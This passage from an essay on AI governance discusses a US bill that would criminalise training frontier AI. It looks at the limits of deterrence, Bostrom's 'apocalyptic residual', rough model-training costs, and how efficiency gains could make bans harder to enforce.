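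This is a problem for deterrence as well as for liberty. If a company already risks dissolution for the model it sells today, it risks little more by building a stronger one. A vague rule may also leave managers unsure how to avoid prosecution, and a threat deters less when the target expects punishment whatever it does. Yudkowsky wants the law's force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", which describes well what assurance requires. A narrower bill might come closer to this. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and thought it might attract Republicans.

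The bill has little chance in the present Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), so for now its penalties deter nobody. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it, which suggests that some of the people it would restrain want to be restrained. An American ban would leave foreign companies free to continue, but the bill would make it American policy to seek agreements with other countries. Pinsent Masons describes a British bill that combines criminal penalties with a duty to seek a global ban.

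### Actors who would accept ruin

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of an "apocalyptic residual", the small number of people or groups who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from common materials. Even if almost everyone had refrained from using them, the few who did not would still have destroyed cities. Punishment cannot deter such actors, because they already accept the worst that a court or an army could do to them, so the only remaining protection is to make sure that they fail.

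None of the four reasons is enough on its own to put a company in this group. Musk once said that even if AI turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", but he also said it would most likely be good. A person who accepts a risk of ruin for a possible gain still responds when the gain becomes less likely or the potential losses grow.

An actor who wanted ruin would find frontier AI expensive to build. Suppose that an advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^25 operations, the threshold in the American bill, would take about seven million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which a rich cult could afford. A model needing a hundred times as much computation would cost $1.4 billion, not counting researchers, data and failed experiments.

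Money would not be enough either. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained scientists and a great deal of money, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. A frontier laboratory needs hundreds of skilled people, as well as suppliers and usually investors. Most of them would have to share the leader's purpose or not know about it, and any who learned of it and disagreed could refuse to help or report him. Even if a government could not deter the leader, it could therefore deter many of the people he depended on.

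This protection may not last. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the $1.4 billion model would cost $14 million after about four and a half years, even if chips became no cheaper. An actor might also skip training by stealing a model or downloading a published one. *Why a research ban?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, argues that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, measures to prevent superintelligence would have to become much more intrusive and would fail sooner. Governments would then have to deter far more people than the heads of a few large companies, and threats would not work on all of them.
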